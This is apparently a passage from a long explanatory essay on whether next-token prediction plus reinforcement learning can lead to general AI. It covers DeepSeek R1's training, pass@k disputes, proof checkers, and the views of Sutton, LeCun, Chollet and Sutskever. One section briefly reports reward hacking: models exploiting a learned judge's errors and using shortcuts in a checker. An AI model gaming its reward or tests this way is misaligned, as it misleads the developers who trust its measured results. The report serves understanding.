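The result refutes the claim that a system built from error-prone predictions must fail at long tasks. But the puzzle suited the method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues could divide it into steps in advance, and they supplied the strategy. A few lines of text held all the information needed for the next call. Each step had one correct answer, short enough for a program to check whether answers matched exactly, so voting could remove errors before they affected later steps.

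Debugging a large program has few of these properties. Nobody knows the steps in advance, two good programmers may make different changes, and a bad decision may cause no visible trouble until much later. If ten calls to a model produce ten different designs, counting votes won't identify the best one. An agent could still test each design, but the tests would have to detect the mistakes that matter.

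## What do reinforcement learning and tools add?

Developers can use software tests to reject a model's finished answers and also to train the model. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, a model attempts tasks, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more likely.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek documented one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters that had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. They skipped fine-tuning on example solutions, because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Each training step worked like this:

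1. The software picks 32 questions, mostly ones with a definite answer in mathematics, programming or logic. The prompt tells the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer.
2. The model writes 16 attempts at each question, sampled at a temperature of 1 and up to 32,768 tokens long.
3. A program scores each attempt. It compares mathematical answers with the known answer and runs code on test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, is for using the required format.
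4. The software compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question: advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.
5. Training makes the tokens of attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those of attempts with a negative advantage less probable. Two further terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once.

Leaving aside the format reward, if 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right one has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9, so rare successes have the most influence. If all 16 fail, no attempt is better than the others, so the model learns nothing from the question.

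Training for 10,400 steps produced a model called R1-Zero. Its average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its attempts also grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although the researchers did not specifically reward either behavior. Accuracy and length both jumped when the researchers doubled the maximum attempt length late in training.

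R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To produce R1, the team added fine-tuning and more reinforcement learning, including rewards based on human preferences. The AIME score hardly changed, at 79.8%, while the score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 24.7 to 87.6. R1-Zero scored 30.3% on SimpleQA, the test of obscure facts, and R1 scored 30.1%. The later stages evidently changed how the model answered much more than which facts it knew.

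Reinforcement learning started from a model already trained by next-token prediction. Guo and colleagues say that the pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let this base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. They also say that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so even the base model didn't learn from human text alone.

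### A different training signal

McGoldrick points out that pretraining and reinforcement learning both make some tokens more probable. Pretraining does this for tokens that came next in an existing text, while reinforcement learning does it for tokens that were part of an attempt that earned a high reward.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) make the comparison exact in *Diversity or Precision?* by rewriting next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which every token is a complete task. Producing the token in the text earns a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and any other token earns zero. A correct solution therefore earns nothing where its wording differs from the text, while repeating the author's mistake earns the full reward. An answer checker instead accepts any wording that leads to the right answer and rejects a misconception however often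 people write it.

However, the checker gives much less feedback than pretraining, which provides a correct answer at every token. An attempt of 10,000 tokens gets a single verdict. That verdict applies to every token, so if a successful attempt contains a pointless detour, training makes the detour more likely too.

### Why a short period of reinforcement can be enough

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, ask why reinforcement learning can improve a model so quickly. They suggest that the pretraining text already contains correct worked solutions to many hard tasks, but that these are rare.

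A made-up example shows how this could work. A model answers yes-or-no questions. It reasons correctly in 10% of its answers and guesses in the rest, so it is right 10% + 45% = 55% of the time. Now we keep only its right answers and retrain it to predict those. Of every 55 right answers, 10 involved reasoning, so the retrained model reasons about 18% of the time. The odds of reasoning have doubled, because the check threw out half of the guesses and none of the reasoned answers. They double again in every round:

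| Rounds of retraining | Answers with reasoning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 55% |
| 1 | 18% | 59% |
| 2 | 31% | 65% |
| 3 | 47% | 74% |
| 4 | 64% | 82% |
| 10 | 99.1% | 99.6% |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. The experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues used a harder yes-or-no task: deciding whether a list of 50 symbols, each +1 or −1, contains an even or odd number of −1s. Knowing any 49 of the symbols doesn't help predict the answer, so a network that tries to answer in one step gets no benefit from learning part of the pattern. Counting the −1s one symbol at a time is easy. In one experiment, a quarter of the training examples included this step-by-step count, and the rest gave only the answer.

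After more than 10 million examples, the model was still right only about half the time when it always chose its most probable token (a temperature of zero). But it had learned the procedure. When it sampled at a temperature of 1, it wrote out the working a quarter of the time and was right whenever it did, which brought its overall accuracy to about 62.5%. At a temperature of zero it never wrote out the working, because after the first token it gave stopping a probability of 60% and continuing 40%. Continuing becomes more probable than stopping once more than a third of the examples include the working. A short period of reinforcement learning also made continuing more probable, and the model's accuracy rose to 100%.

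Tsilivis and colleagues prove a version of this result for a simpler kind of network. They show that the number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically as worked examples become rarer. By the doubling rule, if one example in a million showed its working, 19 rounds would bring the share above a third. Each round would need a great many attempts, though, because at first almost none would include any working.

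The same pattern appeared when models learned to multiply five-digit numbers. Accuracy was close to zero during pretraining, and reinforcement learning then raised it to nearly 100%. But when the numbers had seven digits and only 10% of the examples showed the working, pretraining failed to teach the procedure, so reinforcement learning had no existing skill to improve.

Reinforcement learning could partly solve the problem of rare skills. A model trained only to predict text uses a method about as often as the method appears in its training text, regardless of how well it works. Reinforcement learning can make a rare method common in the model's output if the model has already learned the method and a checker can detect when the method succeeds.

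### Does it create ability or bring it out?

In those experiments, reinforcement learning used only what was already in the base model. Researchers disagree about whether this is also true of models trained on real text.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 5% chance of solving each problem per attempt scores 5% at pass@1 and 99.9% at pass@128. A model that always solves the same 60% of problems and no others scores 60% at both. The second model is far more useful, although the first can solve more problems given enough attempts.

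Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k reached the tens or hundreds. On one set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9% ahead at k = 128. During one training run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

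With so many attempts, a model might reach some right answers by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest AIME problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 5 of 6 problems, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The results for programming were similar, and a program is unlikely to pass all its tests by luck. But the models in the programming and visual tests had received other post-training before reinforcement learning, so only the mathematics results directly compare reinforcement learning with prediction.

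Yue and colleagues conclude that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models find solutions more efficiently but didn't give them new ways to reason. They leave open whether much longer reinforcement learning would change this result. By contrast, a small model trained on R1's written solutions beat its base model at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to get the same gains without further training. Their method favors whole answers to which the base model gives a high probability, whereas lowering the temperature favors probable tokens one at a time. Suppose one opening has a probability of 40% and leads to a single continuation, while another has 60% split evenly among three continuations. At a temperature of 1/4, the model chooses the second opening about 84% of the time. If it instead samples complete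 answers in proportion to the fourth power of their probabilities, as Karan and Du did, it chooses the first opening about 84% of the time.

Nobody can calculate the probability of every possible answer, so the software writes part of an answer, repeatedly rewrites it from a random point, and uses the model's own probabilities to decide whether to keep each rewrite. This takes about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Here are the results for a 7-billion-parameter base model, compared with the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems:

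| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Karan and Du's sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Lowering the temperature achieved two-thirds of reinforcement learning's gain in mathematics, and Karan and Du's method achieved almost 90%, so most of this gain did not require new ability. But this reinforcement learning was modest, lengthening the average mathematics answer only from 600 to 671 tokens. R1-Zero learned to write answers thousands of tokens long, and the experiment doesn't show that better sampling could replace that training.

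### The dispute in 2026

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a fall in pass@256 is a poor test of whether a model has learned anything new. In typical training, the model makes 8 attempts at each problem. If only one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which already puts pass@256 at practically 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower the score on other problems.

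In one study, some problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems were no longer solved. Training only on problems with no successes so far raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. This is good evidence that training can extend the range of problems a model solves, but it doesn't show that the base model entirely lacked the ability, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

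Longer reinforcement learning has had mixed results. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes a project called ProRL in which prolonged training let models solve new problems in some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar domains, but progress stalled in others. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the results also depend on earlier training. Reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly pretrained model improved both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first been fine-tuned on solutions to the same questions, reinforcement learning mainly improved pass@1. However, 32 attempts may be too few to show whether the base model would overtake the one trained with reinforcement learning. In experiments by Yue and colleagues, that sometimes took hundreds of attempts.

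Papers from November 2026 still reach different conclusions. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a three-dollar test of a 14-billion-parameter model, in which reinforcement learning raised pass@1 by 2.1 points but the base model was ahead at pass@64. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the model's final output but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) tries to reconcile the two sides. It finds that training mostly improves performance on easy problems. A model can also learn to solve hard problems, but it tends to forget how to solve some easy ones in the process.

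The small amount of feedback in R1-Zero's training supports the view that most of the ability was already there. The model made about 5.3 million attempts. If each verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit, together they contain no more information than a text file of one novel, which seems far too little to teach a model mathematics from nothing. But a system can learn a lot from little feedback if it does enough computation of its own. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules of Go and became superhuman by playing 4.9 million games against itself, though it also searched through possible moves, which gave it much more feedback than the final results alone.

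From this evidence, I think ordinary reinforcement learning on small open models mostly brings out existing ability, but can go further when developers concentrate on problems at the edge of what the model can do. None of these experiments tested a leading model. Comparisons with a base model are also harder to interpret when its training text includes more than ordinary human writing. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that recent base models can solve difficult problems in a small share of attempts, and that giving them many attempts is an especially informative test after a "reasoning stage" of training.

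### Why regular success is a new ability

For someone who relies on a system, the dispute matters less than it seems, because they need reliability, which pass@1 measures. A model that succeeds once in 20 attempts is of little use if nobody can tell which attempt was right. R1-Zero's failure rate on the AIME fell from 84.4% to 22.1%, a little over half a nine, and this would be a real gain even if the base model could have solved every problem given enough attempts.

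Because errors compound over long tasks, better reliability on short steps can also give a model new abilities. A base model that gets each step of a 50-step task right half the time will complete the task about once in 10^15 attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would produce a success. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it will complete the task about 61% of the time.

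Part of the gain comes from using more computation for each answer. A network applies a fixed number of layers to each token, but it can do longer calculations by writing down intermediate results. Base models also benefit from this. In the AliceAI tests, longer worked examples in the prompt generally improved their scores on a mathematics test.

Repeated sampling is another way to use more computation. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each AIME problem raised R1-Zero's accuracy from 77.9% to 86.7%.

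### What tools change

R1 couldn't use tools, but many current systems can. A tool can replace a step that a model often gets wrong with one that almost never fails. If a model writes a short program to multiply two large numbers, the computer does the arithmetic exactly, and the remaining risk is that the program calculates the wrong thing.

Retrieval helps with facts that a model has never seen or can't recall, such as an obscure person's birthday. The system searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can read the date instead of recalling it. Retrieval can still fail if the search finds nothing, a different person with the same name, or a page with the wrong date.

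Proof checkers offer the strongest guarantee. In the programming language Lean, people or models can write both a theorem and its proof, and a small program rejects the proof if any step is invalid. If a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt, it has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 attempts. Because the checker rejects the failed attempts, pass@500 measures how often a user would get a valid proof.

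Lean can't check whether the formal theorem means what its author intended. A missing condition in a definition can make a famous problem trivial, and Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone who understands the subject still has to read the theorem and its definitions, but Lean can check the hundreds of lines of proof.

This distinction matters for the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published in October 2026, all written by a model it had not released. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and The Next Web's report on the release, many of them came with proofs in Lean, and OpenAI warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. For a formally checked result, mathematicians mainly need to confirm that the statement is the right one and that the result is new and interesting. For the others, they also have to check the argument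 line by line. Until these checks are done, the 722 manuscripts shouldn't all be counted as established theorems. Because the model is unreleased, outsiders can't test how much of its ability came from prediction, reinforcement learning or the use of a checker.

### Tasks without a good check

Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check whether the model succeeded. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* contrasts mathematics and code, which have verifiable answers, with readers' preferences, which are subjective. Few programs can check whether an essay is insightful or a business plan will work.

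Developers can train another model to judge such answers, but the model being trained may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem called reward hacking. Guo and colleagues therefore avoided learned judges for reasoning tasks. They did use one for general questions, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer training against it could lead to reward hacking.

Exact checks also have gaps. A program that compares only final answers will reward a lucky guess or two errors that cancel out. If it scores both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, it encourages guessing, as ordinary test grading does. A model whose code passes every test may have learned only what those tests cover. The 2026 survey mentions models that improved at optimization puzzles by using superficial shortcuts, and warns that gains can depend on exploitable regularities in the checker.

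It is also uncertain how far the gains spread to other tasks. The survey cites experiments in which reinforcement learning on mathematics preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than fine-tuning did. But it also cites a finding that the reasoning learned this way helps much less with general questions than with problems that have checkable answers.

### What the gains cost

Ord, who proposed the half-life model of AI agents, argued in 2025 that the compute needed for further gains from reinforcement learning grows quickly. Using charts that OpenAI had published for o1, he estimated that ten times as much of this training improves results only about as much as letting a model use three times as many tokens per answer. By this estimate, a gain that takes 100 times as many tokens would take 10,000 times as much training. The charts covered few models and tasks, and a better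 training method could change the ratio. Training also happens only once, whereas longer answers use more compute every time someone uses the model.

Chen and colleagues measured diminishing returns on a much smaller scale. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with 20 passes through the same set of mathematics problems. Between the 5th and 20th passes, its average pass@1 on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The last three-quarters of the training barely improved reliability and reduced the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts. Finding new and harder problems might have kept it improving.

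Feedback also takes more time and computation as tasks get longer. Guo and colleagues did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better than DeepSeek-V3 at it. If an agent works on a project for a day and learns only whether it succeeded, that one piece of feedback takes a day of computation. Developers can run many attempts in parallel or check parts of the work along the way, but checking parts requires knowing which intermediate results are good.

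## Is a different way of learning needed?

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards gives a model a goal and feedback on how well it did. Four researchers think that adding it to pretraining still leaves out something important. Richard Sutton thinks the missing part is learning from the consequences of one's own actions. Yann LeCun wants systems that predict abstract states of the world and use those predictions to plan. François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, looks for the ability to learn new skills efficiently. Ilya Sutskever points to how well people generalize from little experience. These proposals overlap, but if one succeeded, that wouldn't show that the others were right.

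### Sutton: learning from consequences

Sutton defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals by adapting one's behavior. In a July 2026 speech, he said that developers train language models to behave like people, without a reward to show whether the behavior is good (金, 2026, *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*). He concluded that such models can't check their own claims or discover new knowledge. In 2025, he told Patel that predicting the next token isn't a goal in his sense, because the prediction doesn't affect which token comes next.

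Suppose a mechanic snaps a rusted bolt while trying to free it. She learns to use less force on the next one. A network trained on her account learns to predict what mechanics write about bolts, but it never tries an action and learns from the failure.

This is a fair description of a base model. It fits deployed systems less well, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero did learn from the results of its own attempts. But R1-Zero got rewards only where its developers had built a checker, and its learning ended when training did. Sutton wants agents that keep learning from whatever happens to them, and he founded Oak Lab with Khurram Javed in July 2026 to build them. *年近70，强化学习之父Sutton创业成立Oak Lab，向LLM范式宣战* (钟, 2026) describes the planned design, called OaK for "options and knowledge". An option is a course of action that takes many steps, such as walking to a door. The agent learns where each option tends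 to lead and plans by combining them. The eventual target is a trillion-parameter agent that learns in real time on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses.

Sutton's evidence comes from older systems, such as AlphaGo and AlphaProof, which DeepMind built to prove theorems in Lean. Both discovered things their developers didn't know. But a computer can simulate Go perfectly, and Lean checks every proof exactly. Sutton also believes the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, which he calls the "big world hypothesis". If he is right, success in Go and Lean is weak evidence of how well reinforcement learning will work elsewhere. AlphaProof also started from a pretrained language model, so it is better evidence for combining reinforcement learning with prediction than for dropping prediction.

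Sutton's claim about discovery may already have a counterexample. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said that he and the company's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* described the claim as unverified. The newsletter writer thezvi treated it as proved in *AI #196* and reported that Anthropic had shortened the version written for the proof checker Lean from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. If the proof stands, a system whose training began with human text has helped make a major discovery. Sutton could reply that a proof checker supplies the feedback he says prediction lacks.

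### LeCun: predicting states of the world

LeCun proposes still training the network to predict, but changing what it predicts. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has $1.03 billion to pursue the idea, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

A network that predicts video pixel by pixel has to guess the movement of every leaf on a tree, which is both impossible and useless for a robot trying to pick up a cup. LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, avoids this. An encoder turns what the camera sees into a list of numbers called an embedding. A predictor takes the current embedding and a proposed action and estimates the embedding of what the camera will see next:

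error = distance between predictor(encoder(now), action) and encoder(later)

Since the error depends only on the embeddings, the encoder can ignore the leaves and keep the position of the cup. But it could also reduce the error to zero by giving every scene the same embedding. Developers have to prevent this, for example by comparing the prediction with the output of a slowly updated copy of the encoder. Next-token training doesn't have this problem, because the correct token is fixed in advance.

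To plan, the software also encodes a picture of the goal. It tries out many sequences of actions in the predictor, picks the one that should end nearest the goal, carries out the first action and then observes the result before planning again. Observing after every action is meant to stop small errors from building up. LeCun considers this buildup the fatal weakness of language models.

Meta tested a different way of learning with V-JEPA 2, a 1.2-billion-parameter model. TuttoTech's *Meta, l’IA che prevede il mondo* (2026) reports that the model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot data. Without any training in the two laboratories where Meta tested it, the model completed 65% to 80% of tasks that involved picking up and placing unfamiliar objects. That is impressive for so little robot data, but it isn't reliable. At 80% per task, a robot would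 complete five in a row about a third of the time.

A network trained to minimize this kind of error tends to predict an average. If a ball may roll left or right, it predicts the middle, where the ball will never be. A language model can avoid this by giving each outcome its own probability. A November 2026 preprint by Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun proposes a partial fix, which HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* explains with a boat. The model predicts where the boat will land if it steers left, but a hidden current carries it two meters further downstream. To estimate where the boat would have landed if it had steered right, the software adds the same two meters to the model's prediction for that choice. This works over short steps because the effects of steering and current are nearly additive, but over longer steps they interact.

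In October 2026, LeCun and colleagues described a hierarchy of JEPAs for making longer plans. TuttoTech explains that the top level predicts furthest ahead, and its predictions become goals for the level below. Other laboratories disagree with LeCun about what to discard. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which also built K2-Horizon, released a world model called PAN 2 in November 2026. WAM's *MBZUAI launches open-source PAN 2 model to simulate physical events* (2026) reports that the model predicts an internal state but then reconstructs the video, so that people can compare its predictions with what happens.

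None of these results shows that a JEPA can do the work of a language model, such as writing a program or reading a contract. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that companies such as AMI Labs disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate their progress.

### Chollet: acquiring new skills

In a 2019 paper, Chollet proposed measuring a system's intelligence by how efficiently it turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, rather than by how skilled it already is. With enough training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, so a high score may reflect only how much practice it had. By Chollet's measure, someone who learns an unfamiliar card game in ten minutes shows more intelligence than a program that needs a million games to reach the same level.

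The Decoder's *$1 million ARC Prize aims to refocus researchers on general AI research* reports that Chollet argued in 2024 that language models mostly memorize patterns from human data. He wanted systems that could write a new program for each new problem. Such a system searches for a short program that turns each example's input into its output, using a neural network to suggest which steps to try first. Chollet also thought that OpenAI had delayed AGI by five to ten years by drawing money and researchers away from other ideas. This objection to the claim that language models are the best route to general intelligence could be right even if they eventually succeed.

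Program search works better than one might expect. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a system with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at about $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that won the 2025 competition, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. The winning system alone had scored 24%, but the two scores may come from different hidden puzzles.

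### Sutskever: generalizing from little

Sutskever says models "generalize dramatically worse than people". In his November 2025 interview with Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other does well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like a more extreme version of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more.

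He also suspects that companies design reinforcement learning tasks with public tests in mind. Together with poor generalization, this would explain why a model can get excellent scores and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and then bring back the first.

The usual example of how efficiently people learn is driving, which Sutskever says a teenager can learn in about 10 hours. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* contrasts its author's 50 hours of supervised practice with the more than 200 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since Waymo's cars drove most of those miles after they could drive. A teenager also starts with about 16 years of experience seeing and moving.

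Evolution may explain some of the gap too. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and evolution had no time to prepare them for either. He concludes that people may have a better learning method. He admits that neurons may do more computation than researchers think, which would complicate this conclusion.

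One candidate for part of that method is a value function, which estimates how well an attempt is going before the final result is known. A chess player who loses a piece for nothing can tell that the move was bad without finishing the game. R1, by contrast, got no feedback in training until it had finished an attempt. Sutskever expects value functions to speed up training, but he says that anything they achieve is possible without them, only more slowly. So they aren't the fundamental thing he thinks is missing. He has ideas about what that is but declined to describe them, so nobody outside his company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), can evaluate them.

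Days after the interview, Sutskever clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing, according to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025). Many people had taken the interview to mean that scaling was over.

### Learning that lasts

Sutton and Sutskever both want continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment and retains what it learns. A deployed language model loses whatever it learned from a conversation once the text leaves its context.

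An AI agent that doesn't learn on the job is less reliable because it keeps repeating its mistakes. Suppose a company's invoices use an unusual date format, and a new employee and an AI agent both misread it in their first week. The employee soon stops making the mistake, but the agent will make it as often in its tenth month as in its first unless someone adds a note to its prompt or retrains it. Notes work well for a date format but less well for a skill people can't put into words, such as judging which customers are about to cancel.

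Sutskever thinks it is misguided to imagine AGI as a finished product that knows how to do every job, because people don't know that either. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", which would know little but could learn to be a programmer or a doctor. His company, SSI, may be working on something similar. *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, August 2026) reported that SSI's first product was meant to overcome the memory limits of existing models and adapt to each user in real time.

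The main technical obstacle is that training a network on something new can damage what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, a method that keeps resetting a few of a network's least useful units. But published tests of that method mainly showed that networks kept their ability to learn new things, which is different from retaining old ones. Developers also have a practical reason to keep the weights fixed, since a model that changes every day may no longer behave as it did when they tested it.

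### What the ARC-AGI tests found

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests so that practice on other tasks would help as little as possible. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small turn-based games. A player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan how to reach it.

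| Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Winner of the 2020 competition (program search) | 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best system in early 2024 | About 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Best system in the 2024 competition | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Language models without extended reasoning, March 2025 | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Best system in the 2025 competition | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
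| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% |

The early results supported Chollet. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%. The later gains came with new methods. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the theme of the 2025 competition as "refinement loops", in which a system repeatedly improves its own attempt.

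All the ARC-AGI-3 scores above come from the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. This harness lets the model carry notes forward but discards its reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) argued that discarding the reasoning forced the model to work out the game again on every turn. When OpenAI let GPT-5.6 Sol keep its reasoning, and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

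ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both arrangements. Astra reached 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own context management. With its reasoning setting turned off, it still scored 96.7% on that harness, compared with 35.2% on the standard one. The tests also measure how many actions a player needs. At its highest reasoning setting on OpenAI's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, had expected people to remain more efficient.

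The standard harness is better for comparing models, and on it the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The other harness seems fairer for testing whether Astra can learn these games, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so "Humans can solve 100%" doesn't describe a typical person.

Defenders of language models can say that the models took less than six months to master a test designed to expose their weaknesses, compared with about five years for ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize also observed Astra writing down compact rules for each game and using them to plan, much as LeCun says an intelligent system should.

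The critics can point out that scores fell back to nearly zero with each new version, so success on the previous one hadn't carried over. Astra's weights didn't change as it played, so everything it learned about a game was in its context. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, which is one reason ARC Prize gives for not claiming that Astra is AGI. The improvement was also uneven. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored the same as its predecessor on Artificial Analysis's broad index and did worse on banking support and long documents. Sutskever's account of the first student would lead us to expect this unevenness, especially if OpenAI had trained Astra on many similar games, which outsiders can't check.

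OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives no ARC-AGI-3 score for the base model, so neither side can use Astra as evidence about prediction alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses "base LLM" to mean a model that answers without extended reasoning, and such models have usually had post-training. So even the zeros on ARC-AGI-2 don't show what next-token training achieves by itself.

### How soon could a new method arrive?

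Even if the critics are right, the delay may be short. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a May 2026 Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, estimates a 25% chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue. His numbers match the formula s/(t + s) for the chance that a wait of t years ends within another s years. The transformer was nine years old, which gives 3/(9 + 3), or 25%.

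The result depends on very little data. Alexander lists six landmarks: neural networks (1950s), multi-layer networks (1967), deep learning (2010), transformers (2017), chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) and chain of thought (2024). One can test his estimate by assuming instead that advances arrive at a constant average rate, and dating the first to 1955:

| Advances counted | Average gap | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years |
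|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks, deep learning, transformers | 31 years | 9% | 15% |
| All six | 14 years | 20% | 30% |
| The four since 2010 | 5 years | 47% | 66% |
| Alexander's method | – | 25% | 36% |

His estimate is within this range, but the range is wide. The highest figures count chatbots and chain of thought, which critics such as LeCun wouldn't consider new paradigms. The next big advance also might not be the one that was missing. If only one in three such advances would supply what was missing, the 25% chance falls to about 8%. Even an 8% chance in three years is too high to support the conclusion Alexander disputes, that AGI must be too far off to worry about.

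He adds that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT were spent scaling up, and the computers now exist. Sutskever agrees that testing an idea needn't take much hardware, since the original transformer experiments used at most 64 chips. This argument works best for a method that learns from recorded data. Sutton's agents would learn by acting in the world, where more chips can't speed up feedback such as a customer's reply or a crop's growth.

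### What would count against each view

| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Sutton: agents must learn from their own experience | A model with fixed weights stays reliable for years in a changing job that offers no automatic checks |
| LeCun: systems should predict abstract states | Given the same video and computation, a network that predicts tokens or pixels plans as well as a JEPA |
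| Chollet: language models lack efficient skill acquisition | A model learns open-ended tasks of a new kind as quickly as people do, on the first version of a test and without practice on similar ones |
| Sutskever: models generalize much worse than people | Training on one textbook's worth of a new subject gives a model the command of it that a good student would have |
| Existing methods are enough | Scores keep rising on published tests but start near zero on each new one, however large the models become |
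| Alexander: a new method would arrive soon | Language models stop improving, and years of well-funded research produce no replacement |

Astra comes closest to the observation against Chollet's view, but ARC-AGI-3 isn't open-ended, and OpenAI had months to prepare for it.

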